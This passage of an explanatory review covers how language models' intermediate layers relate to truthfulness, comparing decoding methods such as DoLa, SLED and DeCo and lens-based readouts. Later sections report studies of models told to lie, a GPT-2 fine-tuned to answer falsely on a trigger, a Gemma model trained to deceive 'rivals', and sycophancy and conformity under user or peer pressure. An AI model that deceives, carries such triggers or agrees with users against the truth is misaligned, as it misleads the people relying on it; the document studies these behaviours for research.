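| LLaMA-2-7B | 58.2 → 67.3 | 33.2 → 34.2 | 59.4 → 62.6 | 31.8 → 31.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B chat | 69.1 → 74.0 | 36.0 → 38.3 | 64.2 → 66.7 | 33.0 → 34.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B instruct | 59.5 → 67.2 | 38.9 → 42.2 | 68.2 → 69.0 | 36.5 → 38.0 |
| LLaMA-3-70B instruct | 74.0 → 76.9 | 44.8 → 48.4 | 70.3 → 74.0 | 41.0 → 43.2 |

On GSM8K, which has problems like the one about the toys, SLED raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1 point in six LLaMA-2 models.

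The earlier layers may contribute little to SLED's large gains on FACTOR. Zhang and colleagues tested SLED at different rates on a subset of the benchmark, where LLaMA-2-7B scored 52% with normal decoding. At a rate of 0.01, SLED can't change any of the top k logits by more than 0.01, yet accuracy was 61.5–66.5%, depending on k. The highest accuracy was 68%, at a rate of 2. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the cut-off, which uses only the last layer, or from some other difference in scoring.

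Zhang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on DoLa's original gains. Their DoLa scores for LLaMA-2-7B, 63.0 on MC2 and 30.6 on MC3, are close to the ones Chuang and colleagues reported for the older LLaMA-7B. But with normal decoding, LLaMA-2-7B scored 19 points higher on MC2 and 13 points higher on MC3 than the older model. The newer model may just be better, but then DoLa's scores should probably have risen too. If the two papers scored normal decoding differently, that difference may explain much of DoLa's original advantage.

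Other methods extrapolate the trend across layers instead of comparing two layers. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extrapolates the probabilities of important tokens beyond the last layer. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's logits across layers, with reported gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA. If late layers were replacing a right answer with a wrong one, extrapolation would tend to strengthen the wrong one.

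### Results on newer models

DoLa's gains mostly disappear in later tests. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered MC1 in 13 of 14 models from the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Gemma and Mixtral families. Their comparison is somewhat unfair to DoLa because they used all the earlier layers as candidates, which tends to work less well than using a selected range.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, tuned DoLa's settings separately for each benchmark and still found little benefit:

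| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 38.6 → 38.7 | 58.6 → 56.7 | 30.2 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B instruct | 31.0 → 33.2 | 52.1 → 51.7 | 25.1 → 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 26.8 → 27.3 | 45.9 → 43.7 | 21.6 → 21.2 |

They trace the problem to the earlier readout. On 1,000 trivia questions, the readout that DoLa subtracted in Llama-3.1-8B had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final output. An even distribution over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76. Subtracting an even distribution raises every token's score by the same amount, so it can't change which token ranks first.

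Yu and colleagues' method, PruneCD, runs the model without a few of its layers, which gives a more informative output to subtract. They remove the layers whose absence lowers MC1 the most. Subtracting this less truthful version's output raised Llama-3.1-8B's MC1 from 38.6 to 42.8.

DoLa also does little about confident errors. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested it on 4,422 factual questions with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. DoLa reduced the number of wrong answers with a probability of at least 95% from 324 to 297 and kept 97.1% of the correct answers. If about half of the original answers were correct, it would have lost about 64 of them, more than twice the number of confident errors it removed. Some of those 27 answers may still be wrong, just with less confidence.

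Huang, Li and colleagues found that in over 35% of Mistral-7B's confident errors, the correct token ranked below 50th. Probes on intermediate layers didn't detect it either, so DoLa may have little to recover in such cases.

Results for other kinds of model are mixed. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes DoLa as inconsistent on audio models and sometimes worse than normal decoding. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) compares two implementations of DoLa on the same 101 image questions. Five of the nine models got the same number of correct answers with both, but Gemma-3 got 48 with the first and 53 with the second, and Phi-3.5-Vision got 36 and 30. A gain or loss of about five points with DoLa could therefore be due to the implementation.

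There is less independent evidence for SLED. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reproduces SLED's LLaMA-2 results, but with help from the method's developers and after a search for the best settings on GSM8K. Rashtchian and Juan report gains of up to 16% on two datasets with newer models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, but both helped develop SLED.

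### Adding an earlier layer instead

Dynamic Correction Decoding (DeCo) adds a readout from an earlier layer to the final one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM can see?*, designed it for models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. They found that when LLaVA-1.5, a 32-layer model, was about to name such an object, the right word was often more likely between layers 20 and 28, before losing probability near the end.

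At each step, DeCo takes the likeliest tokens in the final output and finds the layer from 20 to 28 at which any of them reaches its highest probability. It then adds that layer's logits, z_A:

new logits = z_L + strength × (highest probability at layer A) × z_A

Multiplying by the layer's highest probability gives it less influence when it is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues compared DeCo with DoLa on four models. The first three columns of scores give the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the image, so lower is better. The last three give F1 scores on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, so higher is better.

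| Model | Captions, normal | Captions, DoLa | Captions, DeCo | POPE, normal | POPE, DoLa | POPE, DeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 | 48.4 | 41.2 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 84.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 27.0 | 58.5 | 72.8 | 77.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 | 47.8 | 37.8 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 86.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 46.0 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 86.3 |

DeCo, which adds an earlier layer's output to the final layer's, does better throughout than DoLa, which subtracts it. DoLa slightly worsens the captions of three models, but on POPE both methods improve all four models.

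Some of the POPE gains may come from a shift towards one answer, "yes" or "no". If half the correct answers are "yes", always answering "yes" gives an F1 score of 66.7, well above MiniGPT-4's 58.5. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that contrastive decoding's gains on POPE are misleading.

It isn't contradictory for both approaches to help. Let a layer's lead be the correct token's logit minus the wrong token's. Leaving aside the cut-offs, both methods compute

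combined lead = final lead + λ × earlier lead

where λ is −1 for DoLa and positive for DeCo. In the Washington example, the final lead of "Olympia" is −0.25 and its earlier lead is −2.08. DoLa's combined lead is −0.25 + 2.08 = 1.83, so it corrects the answer because the earlier layer favoured "Seattle" even more strongly. DeCo could correct the same final output only if the earlier layer favoured "Olympia".

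A correction by DoLa is therefore evidence that the earlier layer was more wrong than the final output about those two tokens, while a correction by DeCo is evidence that the earlier layer was right about them. Even DeCo's corrections don't show that the earlier layer is more accurate overall. Suppose the final output answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and layer 20 alone answers 450. If adding layer 20 corrects 60 of the final output's wrong answers and makes 20 correct ones wrong, the combination answers 640 correctly.

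Testing whether an earlier layer is more truthful requires scoring that layer on its own. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this with 200 true claims from FACTOR and the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. In all three models, the last layer predicted the text of the claims better than any earlier layer did.

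## When the model is told or pressed to say something false

A model can give a false answer because the prompt tells it to lie, a user states a wrong opinion, or other speakers agree on a wrong answer. The same model often answers correctly when the prompt contains none of these, so an earlier layer might still contain the correct answer.

A layer's readout can include the true answer, for example among the 100 most likely tokens, but still rank the false one higher. Suppose a user insists that Australia's capital is Sydney, and the full model answers "Sydney". If "Sydney" ranks first at layer 20 and "Canberra" fourth, stopping at that layer would give the same false answer. The earlier layer is more truthful only if it ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney" and the final layer does not.

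To follow this ranking, *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) applies a tuned lens to every layer of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models and computes

margin = logit(unbiased answer) − logit(answer the user favours)

A positive margin means that the layer prefers the unbiased answer. Most studies of lying and social pressure measure something less direct.

### Instructions to lie

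In one experiment, researchers told Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, to complete factual statements either truthfully or falsely. They kept only the statements that the model completed as instructed both times. Then they applied the logit lens at every layer to the last token before the answer, such as the "is" before "Paris" or "Rome".

Zephyr's answer emerged in later layers when the model lied than when it told the truth. The probability of its final answer token rose later and stayed lower, and entropy was higher in the middle and later layers. When the model told the truth, the KL divergence between each layer's readout and the final output started higher but fell earlier and faster. Results were similar with the tuned lens, with two Llama chat models and with other wordings of the instruction. The difference between lying and telling the truth was larger for statements about cities and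 much smaller for a set of facts that the model had learned less well.

These curves follow the token the model ends up giving, so in a lying run they follow "Rome" and don't show where "Paris" ranked. They therefore can't show whether a false answer settles late because it has to replace a true one. The researchers think most of the effect arises because there are more ways to lie than to tell the truth. If a model puts all its probability on "Paris" when telling the truth, and splits it equally among eight wrong cities when lying, entropy is 0 bits for the truth and 3 bits for the lie, even if "Paris" never appears in the lying run.

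Other researchers examined the vectors directly rather than through a lens, in 15 chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families. They asked the models whether simple scientific statements were true, and told them either to answer honestly or to lie. In Llama-2-7B, the vectors for true and false statements separated at around layer 13 or 14. At first, the difference between them pointed the same way under both instructions, but by about layer 19 it had reversed when the model was told to lie. In Qwen-1.8B, which never lied, the difference didn't reverse.

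The researchers conclude that a lying model works out the correct answer and then inverts it. But the middle layers may represent whether the statement is true, while the later layers represent which word to output. An honest model responds to a true statement with "true" and a lying one with "false", so the direction would reverse even if the correct word was never the leading candidate.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how a truth probe can confuse the truth with the answer the model is supposed to give. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. The true bit and the expected answer are always the same with allies and always opposite with rivals, so a probe trained only on ally conversations can't distinguish them. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At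 the last layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, which means it ranked them almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

The true bit was therefore still present at the last layer, where the model gave the false answer. Finding the truth at an earlier layer does not make that layer more truthful than the output. The result is also less surprising because the prompt states the bit, and the vector may just keep a copy of it. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation already scored 1.000 by layer 4. When the models had to infer the bit, none of them lied reliably.

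A low probe score is also weak evidence that the truth has disappeared. Jayabahu compared two probes for Llama-3.1-8B that were both perfect on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### A failure to recover the truth

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 25 simple facts so that it answered correctly unless the question contained a trigger, when it answered wrongly. Nyoma then used the logit lens to look for the true answer in the lying model's intermediate layers, and recovered it in only 5–15% of cases. If the test used the study's 20 held-out facts, that is one to three facts.

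Nyoma concludes that a simple logit lens doesn't support the idea that the model computes the truth and then suppresses it. Nyoma attributes this to the lens, because GPT-2's intermediate vectors don't decode cleanly. This could explain some of the failures, since Balogh found the tuned lens more accurate than the logit lens at GPT-2 Small's intermediate layers. But the logit lens can recover facts from this model, including the capitals that Lv and colleagues traced. Nyoma doesn't report applying the lens to the honest runs, which would show how many true answers it misses.

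The models and their training are also a poor test of the idea. Nyoma used versions of GPT-2 with 117 million and 345 million parameters, which store few facts. In a separate test, the smaller model still answered an average of 7.7 of the 20 held-out questions correctly despite the trigger, so it didn't reliably give false answers outside its training examples. Fine-tuning may also train a model to produce a wrong answer without first producing the right one in its intermediate layers.

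The lying runs passed through a larger number of different top-ranked tokens in the upper layers than the honest runs. A count of these tokens distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.92, which fits the later settling in Zephyr. The low recovery rate suggests that few of the extra tokens were the true answer.

Ni and Zou recovered the model's own answer even less often. In a multiple-choice task, a coordinator told a model which letter to report, regardless of its own answer. At a layer chosen in advance, the readout ranked the model's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Ni and Zou treat this as a failure of the readout, because they knew the model's own answer differed from the letter it reported. Another possibility is that a model doesn't work out its own answer again when it is told what to say.

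### A user's wrong opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to MMLU questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven open models of similar size chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). These rates include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, where the user's opinion may not have overridden a correct answer.

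The researchers then used the logit lens to score the options at each layer:

score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

The option with the highest logit scores 1 and the one with the lowest scores 0. In the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct option nor the user's was clearly ahead, with or without the opinion in the prompt. The scores separated at around layers 16 to 19. The model came to favour the user's option when the prompt included the opinion, and the correct option when it didn't. The KL divergence between the readouts for the two prompts peaked later, at around layer 23.

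Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but they note that the model never develops a strong preference for the correct option when the prompt contains the opinion. On average, then, the opinion prevents the correct option from taking the lead. This differs from the overthinking that Halawi and colleagues found in GPT-J. The opinion takes effect near layer 18, the hard decision layer on most datasets, where the model would otherwise begin to choose.

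The averages could still hide overrides on individual questions. Suppose that at layer 15 the correct option leads on 40 of 100 questions and the user's option leads by similar amounts on another 40. Their average scores at that layer would be about equal, even if all 40 correct leads later disappeared. An experimenter could find these overrides by counting the questions on which the correct option leads the user's at layer 15 but trails it at the end. Some leads would occur by chance, so the experimenter should repeat the count, replacing the user's option with a wrong one that nobody mentioned.

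Looking only at the letters may also miss what the model knows about the content of the answers. Rana's results suggest that this model works out an answer before linking it to a letter, so it might identify the right answer but still output the user's letter.

Other studies place the effect of social pressure at different depths. Ni and Zou report that Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) studied pressure from authority figures and found the correct answer overridden or erased in late layers, as Wang and colleagues did. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) instead traced the damage from disagreeing peers to a group of middle layers.

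Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models detect a user's error even when they agree with it. Pandey measured how much each attention head's output changed between correct and incorrect claims, both when a user stated an opinion and when the model evaluated a statement on its own. In 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40–87% of the heads whose output changed most in one setting were also among those that changed most in the other.

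In Gemma-2-2B, setting the outputs of the 13 shared heads to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model resist pressure from the user. The same check is uninformative for Qwen3-8B because its accuracy stayed at 50%, the score expected from guessing on a true-or-false task.

Like the error signals that Liu and colleagues found, a signal that a claim is wrong doesn't supply the right answer. It can also be present in models that behave very differently. Meta's updated training made Llama-3.3-70B about ten times less sycophantic than Llama-3.1-70B, but the shared heads remained.

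If late layers override a correct judgement, a logit-lens measure of that judgement should peak in the middle of the network and then decline. Pandey tested three models and found a mid-layer peak with an excess of 127% in the smallest, Gemma-2-2B. The excess shrank with model size and was 0% in the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, so the evidence for a late override doesn't extend to that model.

### A wrong majority

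After their test with letters failed, Ni and Zou looked for a fact that the model needs but never states. One example is a question about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", the model has to identify Spain, which Ni and Zou call the bridge. The model first answers alone, then answers again after three scripted speakers all claim that the answer is Rome. The word "Spain" never appears in the conversation. This example only illustrates the method, because the models almost never gave in on questions about capitals. They gave in mostly on questions about birthplaces and universities.

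At the position where the second answer begins, the researchers checked whether the bridge was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens. They compared it with a control bridge from another question of the same type, such as "Japan", that was also absent from the conversation:

readout = (share of layers with the bridge in the top 100) − (share with the control in the top 100)

If "Spain" is in the top 100 at six of eight layers and "Japan" at one, the readout is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. The control matters because a country's name might rank highly in any question about countries.

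Ni and Zou chose the layers for each model before collecting its test data. The table shows the average readouts for cases where the model gave in. For the last column, they hid the model's first answer and reran the second round.

| Model | Layers read | Gave in | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
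| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32 and 34–40 of 42 | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17–23 of 32 | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

With the first answer hidden, the bridge was present in all four models, so they didn't need to work backwards from "Madrid" to "Spain". Hiding the answer also changed how often the models gave in, with the rate rising from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B. The comparison between lenses is less neutral for Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, because Ni and Zou chose those models' layers partly for the Jacobian lens's advantage on other questions.

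The bridge was present but seldom ranked near the top. When Ni and Zou counted only the ten highest-ranked tokens, the readout was 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and 0.00 in the other three models. Finding "Spain" also doesn't show that "Madrid" ever outranked "Rome", because "Spain" isn't an alternative answer to "Rome".

The researchers strengthened the bridge's direction at one layer to test whether the bridge could still affect the answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, this brought back the original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for a control bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and in Gemma and Llama the bridge had no more effect than the control. They picked the best strength after seeing the results, so even the gains in the Qwen models are tentative.

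Ni and Zou came closer to testing whether the truth outranks the falsehood when they let three copies of each model debate freely. They used the Jacobian lens at the same layers to find each copy's highest-ranked candidate answer, which they counted as its hidden vote. After the first exchange, the most common stated answer was correct more often than the most common hidden vote in every model. Depending on the model, the stated answer was correct on 71–81% of questions and the hidden vote on 69–79%.

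In later rounds, Qwen3.6-27B's stated answers fell to 30% and 44% accuracy, while its hidden votes stayed at 66–69%. Of the 648 copies that had been right, only 2 adopted another copy's answer, while 414 switched to an answer that no other copy had given in the previous round, so conformity doesn't explain the drop. The comparison also favours the hidden votes, because they were limited to answers from the start of the debate, while the stated answers were unrestricted.

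The bridge mostly disappeared when a coordinator required the models to give a wrong answer regardless of what they believed. The readout was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other three models, compared with 0.48–0.79 when the models answered alone. This supports the idea that a model told to answer wrongly may not compute the truth at all. It also means that a lens can fail to find the truth in a model that has learned it.

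### A falsehood hidden in the question

Davide and Collovà tested how Minerva-7B, a model trained largely on Italian and English text, responds to false claims in Italian prompts. They presented 25 falsehoods in five ways. Minerva accepted the most, 18 of the 25, when the prompt presupposed the falsehood while asking about something else, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" It accepted only one to four when the prompt asserted the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth.

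Minerva made 29 errors on the 125 prompts. For each error, the researchers checked whether the true name reached the top ten at any layer from 19 to 29. It did in 25 cases with the Jacobian lens, and in 21 of those with the logit lens. With only four disagreements, the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.125). It also depends on the cut-off. In those four cases, the true name ranked 8th or 9th with the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens.

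The Jacobian lens's success rate depends heavily on how high the true name has to rank:

| Best rank at layers 19–29 | Errors | Share of the 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 17% |
| 5th or higher | 20 | 69% |
| 10th or higher | 25 | 86% |

The truth was therefore usually present but seldom ranked first, even at the best of 11 layers for each case. In the 20 cases where the truth ranked between 2nd and 10th, it may or may not have ranked above the falsehood.

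It's also unclear how often the lenses would give false alarms. Davide and Collovà report false alarms only for a linear probe, which wrongly flagged 5 of 20 questions with true premises at layer 28 and 4 of 20 at its best layer. The lenses give only ranks, and the study doesn't test how often a plausible but wrong name reaches the top ten. "Paris" could rank highly after "capital of France" because the words often occur together. The true name typically entered the top ten only 16% of the way through the network. At that depth, the Jacobian lens showed several competing painters for a question about the Mona Lisa, which looks more like association than a settled answer.

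Removing the direction of the false name from layers 19 to 29 corrected 11 of the 25 answers in which the Jacobian lens had found the truth, and made three worse. Removing a random direction corrected none. In those 11 cases, weakening the false name was enough for the model to give the true one, but the true name may never have ranked above the false one at any earlier layer.

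## Latent knowledge or an answer that ignores the context

Minerva's layers may have ranked the true names highly because of word association rather than because the model recognised a false premise. A similar doubt applies even when the true answer ranks first at an earlier layer and a false one ranks first at the end, because a lens shows which answer a layer ranks highest but not how the model arrived at it.

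### Two explanations of the same result

One explanation is that the model has latent knowledge of the right answer, which its late layers override. Halawi and colleagues began with this conjecture, and their results give it some support. The lens finds the right label along a direction that the model later uses for decoding, and removing a few late attention heads recovers part of the lost accuracy. The model could therefore still produce many of the right answers even with false labels in its prompt.

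The other explanation is that the earlier layer hasn't yet used the false context. It returns a context-insensitive prior, the answer the model tends to give regardless of the rest of the prompt, and that prior happens to be right. The same results support this explanation. In early layers, accuracy is about the same with true and false demonstrations, as it would be if those layers ignored the labels. The late heads then add information from the labels, and removing those heads leaves the model closer to its prior.

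In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) describe the effect both ways in one passage, writing that late layers can override correct predictions and that stopping early keeps the model from fully processing misleading context.

Under the prior explanation, the model may still have learned the facts. If it learned in training that Canberra is Australia's capital, we could find this out without a lens by asking the question with no context. The disagreement is about whether an earlier layer still favours the true answer after it has used the false context. If it doesn't, we learn nothing from that layer that we couldn't learn by deleting the context and asking the model again.

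### When ignoring the context pays

An invented example shows how large a gap a prior can produce. The prior is right on 70% of questions, and the earlier layer always follows it. The final output follows the context 90% of the time and the prior the other 10%.

| Context | Earlier layer | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| False | 70% | 0.1 × 70% = 7% |
| True | 70% | 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 97% |

With false context, the earlier layer scores 63 points higher than the final output, even though it can't distinguish true context from false. An experiment that uses only false context therefore can't show whether the earlier layer has latent knowledge or ignores the context, however large the gap, because both explanations predict that the earlier layer will be right and the final output wrong.

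If a share t of the contexts is true, the final output scores 7% + 90% × t. This equals 70% when t is 0.7, so the earlier layer is the better choice only if fewer than 70% of contexts are true. The tie doesn't depend on how often the model follows the context. With a for that rate and p for the accuracy of the prior,

final accuracy = a × t + (1 − a) × p

which equals p when t = p. Following the context replaces some of the prior's answers with the context's, and this helps only if the context is right more often.

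The formula assumes that the model is equally likely to follow the context whether or not its prior is right. Figures from Liu and colleagues allow a more realistic calculation. They asked six models trivia questions with no document, with a document containing the right answer, and with that document after another model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. The last column gives the share of documents that would have to contain the right answer for using the documents to score the same as ignoring them.

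| Model | No document | True document | False document | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 70.8% | 88.8% | 35.8% | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.1% | 83.3% | 34.0% | 51% |
| Llama-2-7B | 61.1% | 84.5% | 31.4% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.9% | 90.6% | 40.6% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.8% | 85.6% | 33.2% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.5% | 81.5% | 30.1% | 26% |

All these scores come from final outputs. A layer that reproduced the no-document answers would be 13 to 35 points more accurate than the final output when the documents are false, and 16 to 38 points less accurate when they are true. In every model, the share of true documents at which the two would be equally accurate is lower than the no-document accuracy, possibly because the models rely on a document more when they don't know the answer.

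Irrelevant documents also lowered accuracy, by 2 to 15 points, although they contained no false answer to the question. A layer whose answers were unaffected by them would be more accurate than the final output, even though no false claim had overridden a true answer.

The same calculation for GPT-J gives a different result. Layer 16 scores 47.7% with permuted labels and 64.0% with correct ones, while the final output scores 37.4% and 65.5%. The two would tie if about 87% of prompts had correct labels and the rest had permuted ones. That figure is very uncertain because layer 16's 1.5-point loss with correct labels is within the margin of error. If the real loss were 3.5 points, the tie would come at about 75%, and if there were no loss, layer 16 would never score below the final output.

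GPT-J's layer 16 also can't be answering from its prior alone, because its accuracy depends on whether the labels are true. It uses some of the information in the false labels but is still more accurate than the final output. This is consistent with the override explanation, but a layer that mostly followed its prior and partly followed the labels would give the same result.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

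A direct test is to give the model true context that contradicts a wrong prior. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, and an encyclopedia entry that names Canberra is then added to the prompt. If layer 20 still gives "Sydney" and the final output gives "Canberra", the earlier layer reflects the prior and is less truthful than the output. If a layer is right both here and when a false passage contradicts a correct prior, it can't be always matching the prior or always matching the context.

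A supporter of the override explanation could fairly reply that the model never knew the answers to questions on which its prior was wrong. But this limits the claim, because the earlier layer would then be a guide only to what the model learned in training rather than to the truth in general.

Comparing the earlier layer with the full model run without any context also helps. In a preliminary test on eight tasks, Halawi and colleagues added a line telling GPT-NeoX to ignore its instructions and output "NONE". Layer 20 did better than the full model, and sometimes better than the full model without demonstrations. In the latter cases, layer 20 had probably used something from the demonstrations, if only which labels the task uses, so its answers reflected more than a prior.

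If a model can't answer without the demonstrations in its prompt, a correct answer in its intermediate layers would have to come from those demonstrations rather than from latent knowledge. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* uses two such tasks. In one, the model infers an arithmetic operation from examples. In the other, it learns invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". Corrupting one demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58. When Qwen3-4B's answer changed from right to wrong on the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time.

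The logit lens showed no early correct answer in this study, as the prior explanation predicts. The correct rule's probability fell from 52% to 39% over a few layers near the end. But it also fell from 62% to 53% when every demonstration was correct, so the decline is not specific to false context.

Linear probes, however, detected both rules in early-to-middle layers, before the lens could decode that information. This doesn't show that the model had settled on the correct rule. The false example also affected attention heads in those layers, and removing the most affected ones improved performance by up to 11% in relative terms, so the damage in this task isn't confined to the late layers. Removing late heads that favoured the corrupted rule helped about as much. The gains were under 2% in Qwen3-4B.

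In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) offer a way to measure how much a model learns from the prompt. They replaced some of the words in each example with unrelated words. In one version, the replacements were consistent, so "school" might always become "apple". In the other, they varied at random, so there was no substitution rule to learn. With 20 demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B classified product reviews with 72.3% accuracy under the consistent cipher and 64.7% under the random one. Accuracy was higher under the consistent cipher in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 9.5 points.

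Researchers could measure the difference between the two versions at every layer. A layer that scored the same on both would not yet be using the cipher, even if the unchanged words let it classify many reviews correctly. Fang and colleagues applied the logit lens to see whether models decode the replaced words, and they describe the trends as promising but weak.

Whether swapped labels are false depends on what the person writing the prompt means by them. Suppose that on a two-label task with swapped labels, layer 20 scores 70% and the final output 30% against the original labels. If the writer intended the swap, the swapped labels are correct and the scores become 30% and 70%, although nothing inside the model has changed.

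Other researchers treat following swapped labels as a skill. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that GPT-3 models lacked it, because their accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but not significantly below it, when every label was flipped. In Halawi and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of GPT-J's final output is also at about the level of guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) states that instruction tuning degraded this skill, and presents a form of training that restores it.

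Evidence on smaller models conflicts. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models can't flip their labels because the words' ordinary meanings prevent it. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), which counted the flipped label as correct, found that all its models, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned the new mapping on tasks that involve understanding a text.

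Rescoring the same prompts can't distinguish between the explanations, because it only reverses the ranking. The prompt has to make clear whether the swapped labels are intentional. One version could say that "positive" means the reviewer disliked the film, and another that some of the labels are mistakes. A layer that gave the same answers to both versions would not be using the instruction. If it adopted the swapped labels only in the first version, it would be doing more than returning a prior.

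An experimenter could run the same question with a neutral context and copy the layer-16 vector from that run into the run with the false context. If the readout at layer 16 barely changes, the false context had little influence on that layer's answer. If the final output barely changes either, the late layers must be taking the false answer from other positions in the prompt. Both prompts should have the same format, or the copied vector may lack information about which labels to use.

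*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) intervenes on components instead. It multiplies a component's output by a constant, α, and measures

effect = average of [P(answer, with the component scaled) − P(answer, unchanged)]

once for the remembered answer and once for the answer in the context. This shows which source a component favours, but the result may not carry over to other prompts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Li and colleagues in which heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memory could switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. An experiment on one kind of false prompt is therefore weak evidence about a head's general role.

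### The control with "A" and "B" as labels

Halawi and colleagues considered whether the model treats permuted labels as an arbitrary new code, regardless of whether they are false. If so, they reasoned, meaningless labels should produce the same curves. To test this, they replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in the film-review dataset SST-2. Accuracy with permuted labels still fell in the late layers, but stopping early no longer beat chance. They concluded that the truth of the labels matters.

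The control does rule out one simple explanation, that the early advantage is unrelated to what the labels mean. It also shows that overthinking can appear when the earlier layer has no usable answer, because even guessing scores higher than a final output that follows the permuted code.

But the control rules out neither a context-insensitive prior nor latent knowledge. A prior would produce this result because ordinary text links praise with the word "positive", not with the letter "A". A model with latent knowledge could produce it too, because the prompt never defines the letters.

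If the demonstrations label every positive review "B", they accurately show a code in which B means positive. They are false only under the experimenters' scoring. A better control would first state that A means positive and then give demonstrations that break this rule.

### The corrupted-context study

Wynn and colleagues built such prompts by replacing the labels in eight classification tasks with unrelated words, such as "river", "stone" and "cloud", and stating in the prompt which word stands for which category. When classifying news articles, for example, the model should output "river" for world news and "stone" for sport. The demonstrations either follow this rule or break it.

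They used these dummy labels because the models seemed to have memorised the original datasets. Without any demonstrations, the models often did at least as well as with correct ones. This suggests memorisation, but a model that could recognise a sports article without having memorised the dataset would show the same pattern.

The dummy labels help distinguish the two explanations because ordinary text gives a model no reason to call world news "river". A layer that did so more often than chance would have to combine the article's topic with a rule found only in the prompt. That would rule out the possibility that the layer ignores the whole prompt, but not that it uses the instruction and ignores the demonstrations. Wynn and colleagues report overthinking on all eight tasks, but the "A" and "B" control shows that overthinking alone isn't enough; the earlier layer also has to score above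 chance.

They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and a version of each with extra training to improve its intermediate predictions. Their aim was practical, to keep bad context from making a model much worse than it would be with none. The method works as follows:

1. The model processes the prompt one layer at a time.
2. From the middle layer onwards, it stops at the first layer whose top label has a probability of at least λ and gives that label.
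3. If no layer reaches λ, it discards the context and gives its zero-shot answer, the one the full model gives with no context.

To choose λ, they compared the method with the zero-shot answer on a separate set of questions:

loss = (1 if the method's answer is wrong, otherwise 0) − (1 if the zero-shot answer is wrong, otherwise 0)

The loss is 1 if the context turns a right answer into a wrong one and −1 if it corrects a wrong answer. A statistical procedure then picks a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the average loss below a chosen limit on similar prompts.

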